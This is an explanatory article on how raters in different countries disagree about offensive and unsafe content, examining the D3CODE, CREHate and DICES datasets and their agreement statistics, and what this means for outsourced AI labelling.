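# How raters from different countries disagree about what is offensive, and what this does to outsourced AI labelling

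## How offensiveness labels are made and who makes them

Social media companies use software to find abusive comments, and AI companies train chatbots not to write them. Both kinds of system learn what counts as offensive from examples that people have judged. These people are called raters (many papers say "annotators"), and all the raters who work on one labelling task form its rater pool. The rater, the commenter and the company that wrote the labelling rules may all be on different continents. Researchers were slow to ask whether where raters live affects the labels, partly because of how the field makes and stores them.

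### One comment, from guideline to model

Suppose someone comments on a news story about late buses: "Typical. You people couldn't organise a queue." A client, such as a social media company, an AI developer or a university group, wants to know whether comments like this are offensive. It first writes a guideline, a set of instructions, definitions and examples that tell raters how to label. Then it sends the comment, with thousands of others, to a crowdsourcing platform (a website where people do small tasks for small payments) or to an outsourcing firm, which employs or contracts raters for the client. If three raters pick "offensive" and two pick "not offensive", the client records the majority label, "offensive", and often passes on only that label.

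Engineers then train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. They run the comment through it, compare the output with the stored label, adjust the program's internal numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the label, and repeat this for the whole collection. Chatbot developers can use the labels to remove offensive text from the training material, or to train a second model that scores the chatbot's replies, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that score well. In either case, the label is whatever most of the raters picked, so the two who saw nothing wrong with the bus comment have no influence on the classifier or the chatbot.

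*Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) describes a project to label 80,000 English tweets. The researchers started with seven categories, including offensive, abusive, aggressive and hateful. In trial rounds, raters confused the first three so often that the researchers merged them into "abusive". They also dropped "cyberbullying" because hardly anyone chose it. Five raters then labelled each tweet as abusive, hateful, normal or spam, at a starting rate of five cents for ten tweets. At least four raters agreed on about 56% of the tweets. Another 37% were labelled on three votes, and the remaining 7.5% on two, which can be enough to win when there are four labels. The researchers considered this very strong agreement, though for roughly 44% of the tweets at least two of the five raters had chosen a different label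 from the one in the dataset.

### Offensive, toxic, hateful, unsafe

Raters in those trial rounds had to confirm that they had read a definition of each label before they began, which also shows how unclear the labels are. The definitions differ a good deal on paper. Founta and colleagues defined offensive language as profane or very rude language meant to insult a person or a group. Hate speech must involve hostility based on something like race, religion, disability or gender. Calling a stranger a useless idiot is offensive but not hateful. The bus comment could be either or neither, depending on who "you people" are.

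Two large comment collections from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, use the label "toxic", which usually describes remarks that would spoil a conversation. "Unsafe" mostly describes AI replies, and it includes content with no rude words, such as dangerous medical advice.

Studies of raters in different countries have used all of these questions, sometimes more than one on the same material. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in 21 countries to rate, on a five-point scale, the offensiveness of comments that Jigsaw's raters had already scored for toxicity. Half of those people saw a definition of "extremely offensive", worded almost exactly like the one on Founta's task, and the other half used their own. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked raters in five countries to choose between "hate" and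 "non-hate", producing a dataset called CREHate. A gap of half a point on an offensiveness scale can't be measured against a gap of ten percentage points in "hate" votes, and a country whose raters are strict on one question could be lenient on the other. Results from such studies can agree in direction, but nobody should combine their numbers in one ranking.

### Asking for an opinion or asking for a rule

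A client can ask raters for two kinds of annotation, which *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named descriptive and prescriptive. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own judgement. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a rule that someone else has set, even if they disagree with it. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, but a platform that has to enforce one content policy on everybody needs prescriptive annotation, as do most clients of outsourcing firms.

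The same three-to-two vote means different things depending on whether the client asked raters for their opinions or asked them to apply a rule. If it asked for opinions, the two raters who found the bus comment harmless have shown a little about how people see such remarks. Five raters can't show much, since Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens of people, if not hundreds. If the client asked raters to apply a rule, the split means somebody made a mistake. Either two or three raters misapplied the guideline and the client should retrain them, or the guideline doesn't cover "you people" and the client should rewrite it.

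Descriptive annotation has no correct answer to check labels against, so a sincere minority opinion looks the same as a misreading or a careless click. In prescriptive annotation, somebody has to decide which belief the rule will contain, and the raters have no say in that decision.

Many datasets don't clearly ask raters either for their own opinions or to apply a set rule. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of abusive language and could not classify two of them as either type. The guideline for one of the two told raters to look for tweets with a "problematic" hashtag, but raters had to decide for themselves what was problematic. When raters disagree about an item in such a dataset, later users cannot tell whether to treat the disagreement as opinion or as error.

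### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Here are the labels two raters gave to ten comments, with O for offensive and N for not offensive.

| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | O | O | O | N | N | N | N | N | N | N |
| Rater 2 | O | O | N | O | N | N | N | N | N | N |

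They agree on eight comments out of ten, or 80%. But two people who never read the comments would also agree fairly often, simply because both say "not offensive" most of the time. Chance-corrected agreement takes that part out. The best-known version for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.80, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater calls 30% of the comments offensive. If both labelled at random at that rate, they would both say "offensive" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both say "not offensive" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

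Suppose instead that each rater flags only one comment, and they flag different ones. They still agree on eight out of ten, but expected agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11. That seems fair, because the two raters never agreed that a comment was offensive. Real data is close to this example, since Founta and colleagues put the share of abusive posts on Twitter at between 0.1% and 3%. When so few posts are abusive, raters can easily reach a high percentage agreement even if they disagree about which ones are.

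For larger groups, researchers use related statistics, chiefly Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to test how much the wording of the task changes agreement. They randomly split 60 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets.

| What raters received | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
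| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If the 73.9% figure is an average over pairs of raters, the kappa implies that guessing would have produced about 67%, so the raters agreed only slightly more than chance. In the last row, people who got a one-sentence definition agreed no more than people whom the researchers had asked for their feelings, so a definition at the top of the page does not make a task prescriptive in practice.

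The experiment used only tweets on which earlier raters had split two to one, so agreement on everyday material would probably be higher in all three groups. All the participants lived in one country, so the experiment shows that a detailed guideline can increase agreement among people from the same place, but not whether it would do so among people from different places.

Agreement statistics such as kappa also don't show whether judgements of offensiveness differ by country. Raters from a single country can reach a high kappa on a judgement that people elsewhere would reject. In a mixed pool, a low kappa shows that raters disagree, but not whether they disagree between countries or within them.

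### What the majority label leaves out

Suppose that, of the five raters who voted on the bus comment, the three who said "offensive" live in country A and the two who said "not offensive" live in country B. The stored label is "offensive", which does not show that the raters split by country. If the platform had happened to supply two raters from A and three from B, with the same opinions in each country, the label would have been "not offensive".

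How much of this a later user can recover depends on what the dataset's makers publish. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail, which for the bus comment would look like this:

| What the makers publish | What a later user sees |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Offensive |
| Share of votes | 60% offensive |
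| Each rater's label, without background | Raters 1, 2 and 3 offensive; raters 4 and 5 not |
| Each rater's label, with background | Raters 1, 2 and 3, from A, offensive; raters 4 and 5, from B, not |

Only the bottom row shows how countries differ, and only if the background includes country. The top row is the most common form of release.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured how well raters agreed with the majority labels they had helped produce, by computing Cohen's kappa between each rater and the majority on the items that rater had judged. In a collection of texts labelled for emotion, 27 of 82 raters scored below 0.3 on "disgust". In another, labelled for positive or negative sentiment, about a third of nearly 1,500 raters were in very low agreement with the majority. Each rater's own vote counted towards the majority, so if anything these figures overstate the agreement. Some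 of these raters were no doubt careless, but carelessness would not obviously explain why Black raters agreed with the majority less on average than White raters (0.37 against 0.42), though this gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The comparison covered race, gender and politics, but not country.

### The missing country records

Lee and colleagues list seven older English datasets of toxic or hateful language labelled by crowdworkers. They give the raters' country as "N/A" for six of them. The raters for the seventh, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, came from the United States and Canada. The posts in these datasets came largely from Twitter and other platforms with mostly American users.

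Not recording where raters lived made sense under the assumptions of the time. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes each item has one correct label, which is probably the most popular answer. On that view, raters are interchangeable, so it matters little where they live. Researchers who worried about bias looked first at race, gender and politics, and *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) found that culture had received comparatively little attention. Those who did study culture tended to compare languages. Lee and colleagues observe that this treats all English speakers as members of one culture.

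"N/A" understates what is known about at least one of the six datasets. The 80,000-tweet dataset's creators asked raters for their nationality. The raters came from 114 countries, and 48% were Venezuelan, 9.8% American, 6.3% Egyptian and 4% Indian. So the largest group judging these English tweets, a large share of them probably written by Americans, came from a Spanish-speaking country. If every rater had done the same amount of work and the platform had assigned tweets at random, Venezuelans would have cast at least three of the five votes on about 46% of the tweets. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that the dataset was released with majority labels only, so we can't tell from the published data whether this changed any labels. The nationalities are given for the pool as a whole, and users can't connect them to individual votes.

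Other projects on the same platform, CrowdFlower, had similarly mixed crowds. *Mean Birds* (2017), a study of bullying on Twitter, used raters from 56 countries, with large groups from the United States, Venezuela, Russia and Nigeria. In *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce*, Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2018) compared the platform's workers in ten countries and found large differences in demographic make-up and in how much the income mattered to them. Differences between two countries' raters may therefore come partly from the sorts of people who sign up in each.

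Commercial AI developers publish even less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models. Twelve of the questions cover how companies acquire data, and one of those asks how the people who produce training data are paid, where they are located and what protections they have. The average score on the twelve was 31%, with Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. These group scores do not show how many companies answered the question about workers, but Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on all twelve, so those three did not answer it.

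Researchers can't add raters' countries to older datasets that didn't record them. To find out whether raters in different countries judge differently, they have had to collect new labels through parallel annotation, in which several groups of raters label the same items and researchers record each group's labels separately. Lee and colleagues had five raters from each of five English-speaking countries label each post, then took the majority label for each country. All five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

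## Experiments in which raters from many countries judged the same English posts

Some of the mismatch that Lee and colleagues found between the five countries' labels was unrelated to country. People in the same town also disagree about which posts are hateful, and a panel of five can give a borderline post either label. An experiment on country differences therefore needs to separate this ordinary disagreement from the effect of country. It also needs rater pools that differ in little besides country, which is much harder to arrange.

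Researchers have studied the question since at least 2018, when Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues published *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, a statistical analysis of crowdworkers' ratings. Davani and colleagues cite it and CREHate for finding statistically significant differences between countries, meaning differences that chance would not easily explain. D3CODE and CREHate both came later; D3CODE covers 21 countries but has only a few raters from each region on any one comment, while CREHate has a full panel from each country but covers only five.

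### How D3CODE collected its ratings

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, analyses the same ratings as the D3CODE paper, so the two count as one experiment. The researchers used an online survey pool to recruit 4,309 people who said they read and wrote English well, with at least 500 in each of eight regions. In a 2023 preprint, Davani and colleagues explain that they avoided dedicated labelling platforms because most draw their workers from too few cultures.

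| Region | Countries and number of raters |
|---|---|
| Arab Culture | Egypt 225, Qatar 57, United Arab Emirates 234 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | India 444, Singapore 110 |
| Latin America | Argentina 149, Brazil 237, Mexico 163 |
| North America | Canada 378, United States 173 |
| Oceania | Australia 184, New Zealand 333 |
| Sinosphere | China 176, Japan 100, South Korea 43, Vietnam 221 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ghana 164, Nigeria 366 |
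| Western Europe | Germany 109, Netherlands 138, United Kingdom 305 |

Each person rated 35 real comments and five check items with fixed answers. At least three people in every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Based on the totals, the average was about 33 ratings per comment, or four per region. In the files that Davani and colleagues released, ratings run from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"), and a rating of 2 or more counts as offensive in analyses that need a yes-or-no answer.

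This means that each D3CODE comment was rated by people from every region, but not by people from every country. The Arab Culture ratings for a comment could come from any mix of Egyptians, Qataris and Emiratis, and South Korea's 43 raters could together have rated at most a third of the comments. A difference between two countries' averages may therefore come partly from differences in which comments their raters received.

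The researchers also chose the comments to provoke disagreement. They picked half of them because Jigsaw's original raters had been divided, with average toxicity scores clustered around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another 40% mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% contain moral language that a program had flagged. This is a sensible way to study disagreement, since comments that everyone finds harmless would show little of it. But most comments on a real platform are easier to judge, so D3CODE probably overstates how much raters in different regions would disagree in ordinary labelling.

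### Average ratings by region

Raters in the Arab Culture countries gave the highest average rating, 1.19, followed by raters in Latin America with 1.13. Raters in the Sinosphere and Oceania gave the lowest, both 0.80. When Davani and colleagues compared each region with every other, 25 of the 28 pairs differed significantly. The exceptions were Sub-Saharan Africa with the Indian Cultural Sphere, Western Europe with North America, and the Sinosphere with Oceania. Raters in Arab Culture, Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian Cultural Sphere were more likely to find comments offensive than raters in the other four regions. The differences remained when the researchers allowed for age, gender and self-reported social status.

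These gaps are real but fairly small. The largest, 0.39, is about a tenth of the scale. In the four regions named, individual ratings had a standard deviation of between 1.2 and 1.5, so the strictest and most lenient regions were a little under 0.3 standard deviations apart. The gap would be about the same if two regions agreed on nine comments in ten and, on the tenth, one gave the top score and the other gave zero. With around 150,000 ratings, even a small gap can be statistically significant, so the result for 25 of the 28 pairs is evidence that regions differ but a very poor guide to how much.

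A regional average can also depend heavily on one country. Raters in China averaged below 0.6, and those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. China supplied about a third of the Sinosphere's raters. If everyone's ratings carried equal weight, the other two-thirds must have averaged about 0.9 or more, and without China the Sinosphere would not have tied with Oceania for last place. In the Indian Cultural Sphere, India averaged above 1.2 but the region as a whole averaged less than Latin America's 1.13, so by the same arithmetic Singapore's raters can't have averaged much more than 0.85. That puts them closer to Australians and New Zealanders than to the Indians the researchers grouped them with.

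Davani and colleagues suspected that the Chinese pool was unusual. Two-thirds of its members were between 30 and 50 years old, while that age group made up no more than half of the pool in any other country. When they reran the regional analysis without China, the regional differences remained. The claim that regions differ therefore doesn't depend on the Chinese data, but the low Chinese ratings are still unexplained. Age alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because adjusting for it barely changed the regional results. The ratings may reflect Chinese norms or the kind of person in China who reads English well and joins an online survey pool.

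The researchers wanted at least 15% of each region's raters to be 50 or older, but only 13% were in Latin America and 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa. In Ghana and Vietnam, more than 70% of raters were 30 or younger.

### Comments on which the regions split

Raters disagreed most about comments that name social groups, although Davani and colleagues had not selected these for being divisive. The standard deviation of the labels each comment received averaged 0.47 for comments naming a group, 0.41 for those selected because earlier raters had been divided, and 0.31 for those with moral language. These values suggest that the researchers used the yes-or-no version of the ratings, for which the maximum standard deviation is 0.5. If so, a typical comment about a social group split raters about two to one, a typical disputed comment about four to one, and a typical comment with moral language about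 eight to one.

The majority view also differed more between regions on comments about Christians, Jews, Muslims, and transgender, lesbian, gay or bisexual people. In one of the most divisive comments, the commenter asks whether God's law changes because a growing majority of Americans support adultery, and lists abortion, same-sex marriage and "even theft" under that term. Most raters in Arab Culture, the Indian Cultural Sphere, Latin America and North America called it offensive, while most in Oceania, the Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not.

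Sub-Saharan African raters were generally stricter than North Americans, but here the North Americans found the comment offensive and the sub-Saharan Africans did not. Two people could also call it offensive for opposite reasons, one because it puts same-sex marriage next to theft and the other because it mentions God and adultery together, and their ratings would not show the difference.

Examples like this one are weak evidence about regions, because each regional majority rests on three or four people. If opinion on a comment were evenly divided in every region, each majority would in effect be a coin toss, and eight coin tosses split four to four about 27% of the time. Among 4,554 comments, many of them chosen for being divisive, some four-to-four splits would turn up even if region made no difference.

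### Agreement within and across regions

Average ratings show whether raters in one region are stricter than those in another, but not whether people within a region agree about which comments are offensive. To measure that agreement, Davani and colleagues used the Group Association Index, which divides raters' agreement with others from their own region by their agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that they agree more with people from their own region. North American raters' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.14, and their agreement with everyone outside North America was 0.11. This gives a ratio of 1.31 (the published ratios come from unrounded figures).

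| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with all other raters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab Culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

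The regions at the top of this table did not have extreme average ratings. Raters in Arab Culture and Latin America gave the highest ratings, but these regions have middling ratios, which means their raters didn't agree especially well on which posts deserved them. Raters in the Sinosphere agreed with one another no better than with people on other continents. This may only mean that China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam don't belong in one group for this purpose, since the Chinese raters behaved so differently from the rest of their region.

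The ratio of 1.36 describes the step from 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Both numbers are so close to zero that a tiny difference between them makes a large ratio. Agreement within regions ranges from 0.09 to 0.14, which is very low even for this kind of task. The British crowdworkers whom Röttger and colleagues asked for their personal feelings about disputed tweets reached 0.20 on a similar statistic. Choosing ambiguous comments lowers all such figures. Even so, a client who hired three Nigerians or three Canadians to label D3CODE's comments would get three rather different sets of labels.

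### CREHate's posts and panels

Lee and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, with 1,580 posts and raters from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. They took 980 of the posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which is mostly American. To balance this, they asked residents of the other four countries which groups people there insult and which words they use, then searched for those words on Reddit and in the comments under news channels' YouTube videos. Two people from the country of origin first voted on whether each of these posts was hateful. For each country, the researchers kept 50 posts with no "hate" votes, 50 with one and 50 with two, so the first two voters had disagreed on a third of the 600 local posts.

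In the main task, 1,061 raters read definitions and examples before they voted. All five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of posts. One country differed from the other four on 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3%. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. Labels differed significantly between the two countries in eight of the ten pairs.

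Average agreement between pairs of countries was lower on the local posts (76.2%) than on those from the older collection (80.5%). It was lowest on the Australian posts, at 72.9%. One Australian comment used a slang word for Aboriginal people. Most raters in Australia, Britain and South Africa called it hate, while most in Singapore and the United States did not. Lee and colleagues list the word among those that take local knowledge to understand, so some of the raters who saw no hate may not have recognised a slur. This is a different problem from a disagreement about values, and a glossary might solve it.

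### Countries against randomly mixed panels

CREHate usefully tests how often panels of five would disagree regardless of country. Each post has 25 votes, five from each country. For every post, Lee and colleagues drew two groups of five votes at random, ignoring country, and compared the groups' majority labels. They repeated this procedure across all the posts 100,000 times. On average, the two labels matched on 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

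| Panels compared | Posts with the same label | Distance from the random average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% | 3.22 above |
| United States and Britain | about 82.5% | 1.77 above |
| Random mixed groups | 81% | 0 |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% | 2.62 below |
| Britain and Singapore | about 77% | 5.01 below |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% | 8.44 below |

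(The two approximate percentages are worked out from the distances in the last column.)

The lower rows show that differences between individuals can't fully explain the differences between countries, because a gap of more than eight standard deviations is too large to be chance. Standard deviations measure how sure we can be that the effect is real, while the percentages show its size. Two random groups give different labels to about 300 of the 1,580 posts, compared with about 335 for an average pair of countries and about 410 for Singapore and South Africa. Most of the disagreement between two countries' labels would therefore remain if raters were grouped at random.

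By a rough estimate, five random panels would all agree on about 61% of posts if they split four to one and three to two as often as the countries' panels did. The five countries all agreed on 56.2%, which suggests that the disagreement is due more to the small size of the panels than to where their members live.

The test probably understates the country effect a little, because the mixed groups also differ in which countries their raters come from. One random group might include three Singaporeans and another none. A stricter test would compare two panels from the same country, which would take ten raters per country instead of five.

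### Sarcasm and divisive topics

Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the 692 posts on which at least one country differed. Two of the researchers read each post and chose a likely reason for the disagreement from an existing list. Their initial choices matched only moderately well (Cohen's kappa was 0.556), and they settled the rest by discussion. They attributed 44.3% of the cases to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. The most common specific reason was sarcasm, followed by what they call personal bias (raters holding opposing opinions on a divisive topic), swearing, and missing information that the reader needs. One post in that last group joked about the repeal of "377A", which makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know that this was Singapore's law against sex between men.

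The explanation is plausible, since sarcasm relies on assumptions that people in different countries may not share, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody asked the raters why they had voted as they did, so the reasons are guesses by two people who read the posts. The researchers also looked only at posts that had caused disagreement. Without a matching sample of posts on which all five countries agreed, we can't tell whether sarcasm is more common in disputed posts or just common on Reddit. Even if sarcasm does cause disagreement, it could cause as much between two Australians as between an Australian and a Singaporean.

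### Singapore and the recruitment platforms

Singapore's labels tended to differ most from those of the other countries, but Lee and colleagues also recruited its raters through a different platform. They used Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. They acknowledge that each platform has its own kind of user, which could bias the comparison. The random-group test can't separate the effect of country from that of platform, because it detects any difference between the pools.

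There is some evidence that differences between platforms don't explain all of the disagreement between countries. Raters from Australia, Britain and the United States agreed with one another more than raters from any other pair of countries did. So British raters on Prolific agreed more with Americans on Mechanical Turk than with South Africans on Prolific. If platforms were the main cause, the British raters should have agreed more with the South Africans. This evidence covers only the four countries on the two larger platforms. All of Tictag's raters were Singaporean, so the effect of the platform can't be distinguished from the effect of the country for Singapore.

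Two other features of the data could make Singapore look more distinctive than it is. It had only 103 raters, who must have given around 77 votes each, compared with about 20 for each of the 405 British raters, so one unusual rater could affect Singapore's results much more. Singaporeans also agreed least among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.344, just below South Africa's 0.351 and well below the American figure of 0.462. When a panel is divided, its majority label is close to random on many posts, so it matches other countries' labels less often. Singapore and South Africa, which had the most divided panels, also had the lowest agreement of any pair in the study. Some of the difference between them may therefore be noise within each country.

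The pools also differed in age and race. Only 3% of the American raters were in their twenties, against 73% of the South Africans. All the Singaporean raters described themselves as Asian, 77% of the South Africans as Black and 89% of the British as White. Lee and colleagues found that labels varied significantly by race, gender and education as well as by country. A difference between Britain and South Africa is therefore also largely a difference between White and Black raters, and CREHate has too few Black British or White South African raters to separate the effects of country and race.

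### Raters whom the checks removed

Both projects used check items to remove careless raters, on the assumption that some judgements are the same everywhere. Davani and colleagues wrote five comments that they all considered "not offensive at all", including "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on." They discarded anyone who rated one of these differently. Most of these people were presumably clicking at random, but the check would also have removed anyone who finds it dismissive to tell a stranger that life will go on, or who habitually avoids the bottom of a scale. The researchers also removed people who gave similar answers to every item, though a tolerant person might sincerely do that.

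In CREHate, two of the four check items were instructions to choose a particular label. The other two were posts on which raters from all five countries had already agreed, and raters had to match that consensus to stay in the dataset. This is a reasonable test of attention, but it also removes people whose views are unusual by international standards, which is a drawback in a study of whether views differ between countries. In both projects, the exclusions probably make raters look more alike than they are. The size of this effect depends on how many raters were excluded from each country.

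### People missing from both pools

In both experiments, all the posts and the raters' instructions were in English. This excludes few people in Australia, but in Egypt, Brazil or Vietnam it limits the pool to people who read English well, who may be more educated or see more American media than other people there. Davani and colleagues say that their participants may not represent their regions. They used English to reproduce the usual conditions of data labelling, in which people around the world label English text whether or not it is their first language.

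Poor English might explain some of the regional differences, but raters' reports of confusion complicate that explanation. Raters in D3CODE could answer that they did not understand a comment. On average, people in Oceania, North America and Western Europe did so for about 6% of comments, and people in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere for about 2%. Ghanaians and Vietnamese are unlikely to have understood American internet arguments better than Americans and Canadians did. They may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, perhaps because they thought it would count against them, and given a rating anyway. Davani and colleagues dropped the "I do not understand" answers before the rest of their analysis, but they could not identify and remove guesses recorded as ratings.

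Neither dataset includes anyone from Kenya or the Philippines, two of the countries where outsourcing firms employ people to do this work. D3CODE's Sub-Saharan African raters are from Nigeria and Ghana, and CREHate's only African country is South Africa. The largest national group in D3CODE is its 444 Indian raters. Their high average suggests that Indian raters using their own judgement would mark more of these comments as offensive than most other groups would. But they came from a survey pool, spent about 15 minutes on the task and had no client to satisfy, so their ratings may differ from the labels that an Indian outsourcing firm would deliver.

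## Experiments in which raters from different countries judged AI output

A rater who judges a chatbot's reply, rather than a single post, also has to consider how the reply handles the user's message. Suppose a user types the comment about people who "couldn't organise a queue" into a chatbot. Without using a rude word, the chatbot could agree that those people are hopeless, ask which bus the user was waiting for, or object that late buses are no reason to insult anyone. Two raters who both find the comment offensive may still disagree about the reply that asks which bus. One sees it as a harmless change of subject, while the other thinks that leaving an insult unchallenged amounts to accepting it.

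Raters in two countries could judge AI replies differently even if they agreed on which posts were offensive, because they may have different ideas about what a decent listener should do when someone says something offensive, and whether a machine should do the same.

### DICES and its American and Indian raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. DICES-990 has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. DICES-350 has 350 conversations and 123 raters, all in the United States. Raters saw a conversation of up to five turns and judged only the chatbot's last reply. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes the raters as paid contractors. This makes them more like outsourced labellers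 than D3CODE's survey participants were.

The main strength of DICES-990 is its 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The researchers collected them in two rounds, and in the second they used equal numbers of raters from the two countries, about 17 from each per conversation. D3CODE, by comparison, had about four ratings per region for each comment.

Many of the conversations are hard to judge because little happens in them. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models can imitate human survey answers, reuses DICES-990 and includes one conversation as an example. The chatbot asks whether the user is going to be okay, the user says yes, and the chatbot says it is glad to hear it. It then adds, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." A rater could find that considerate, cold or confused, and has to decide whether it is unsafe.

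In DICES-990, a rater's combined rating for a reply is "unsafe" if they answer "yes" to any of 24 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. This rule magnifies small differences in caution. If errors are independent, a rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions about harmless replies will rate about 21% of those replies unsafe (1 − 0.99²⁴). With a 2% error rate, the figure is about 38%. Real answers are probably correlated, which would shrink the effect, but a slight difference in how readily people answer "yes" could still produce a gap between countries in the combined ratings.

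Raters from the same country can also disagree widely. In one DICES-350 conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answers, "Great! I will be here when you return!" The reply is cheerful and contains no offensive word, so a rater can object only to the chatbot going along with the user. Of 104 American raters, 61 called it unsafe and 35 called it safe. Black raters called it unsafe more often (70%) than White raters did (36%). These percentages come from 23 Black and 25 White raters, and Homan and colleagues presumably chose the example because it is striking. Still, a pool's ethnic make-up could clearly change the label on a reply like this one.

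### Country in the analyses of DICES

DICES-990 could be used to measure how far American and Indian raters differ, but its creators have mostly analysed other things. Aroyo and colleagues concentrate on DICES-350 because its raters are better balanced by age and ethnicity. *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) also uses DICES-350, whose raters are all in the United States, so its results can't be used to compare countries. The paper introduces the Group Association Index, which Davani and colleagues later applied to D3CODE's regions.

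Their framework includes a test that would suit DICES-990. They keep the ratings fixed, randomly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, and recalculate the agreement within a group. After many shuffles, they count how often a random group produces a result as extreme as the real one. Each rater's ratings stay together, so if a few unusually strict people caused a group's result, random groups that include them will look unusual too. The random-group test on CREHate lacked this protection because Lee and colleagues shuffled the votes separately for each post. DICES-990 is public and records each rater's country, so anyone could run the stricter test on it.

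*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, did find that chatbot safety ratings differed significantly between geographic regions, and also between annotation platforms. A significant difference need not be large, and if each country's raters came through a different platform, it may partly reflect the platform, as with CREHate's Singaporean panel.

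Homan and colleagues carried out the most elaborate analysis, with 252 raters from both collections. They coded each rating as 0 for safe, 1 for unsure or 2 for unsafe, and fitted multilevel models, which in simplified form look like this:

Q = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Q is the rating that rater i gives to conversation j, and α is a baseline. αᵢ accounts for how strict the rater is in general, and γⱼ for how bad the conversation is. The Xs describe the rater's background, each β is the effect of one characteristic, and ε is the remainder. Without αᵢ, 300 ratings from one strict person would count as 300 separate pieces of evidence that their whole group is strict.

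These models include ethnicity, gender, age, education and the round of data collection, but not country. They therefore can't show how large the gap between the United States and India is, or whether it is wider for women or for older people.

The nearest substitute is the category "South Asian". Ethnicity alone made no clear difference to safety ratings, but South Asian women were substantially less likely than White raters of either sex to call a reply safe. East Asian women, by contrast, were about 54% less likely than White men to call one unsafe. The result for South Asian women is not reliable evidence about Indian women, because only 46 raters described themselves as South Asian, while at least 80 Indian raters remained after the researchers had removed unreliable ones. Even if all 46 lived in India, they would make up little more than half of the Indian raters, and some of them probably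 lived in the United States.

South Asian raters were nearly six times less likely to call a reply safe in the last round, DICES-350, than in the first, while white raters' chance of choosing "unsafe" rose only from 7% to 13%. DICES-350 contains more serious harm, and Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of colour are more sensitive to it. But the change among South Asian raters may partly reflect country, because everyone in the last round lived in the United States, while many of the South Asian raters in the first presumably lived in India. If so, raters in India were more lenient than South Asian raters in the United States, and D3CODE's strict Indian averages would not carry over to chatbot replies.

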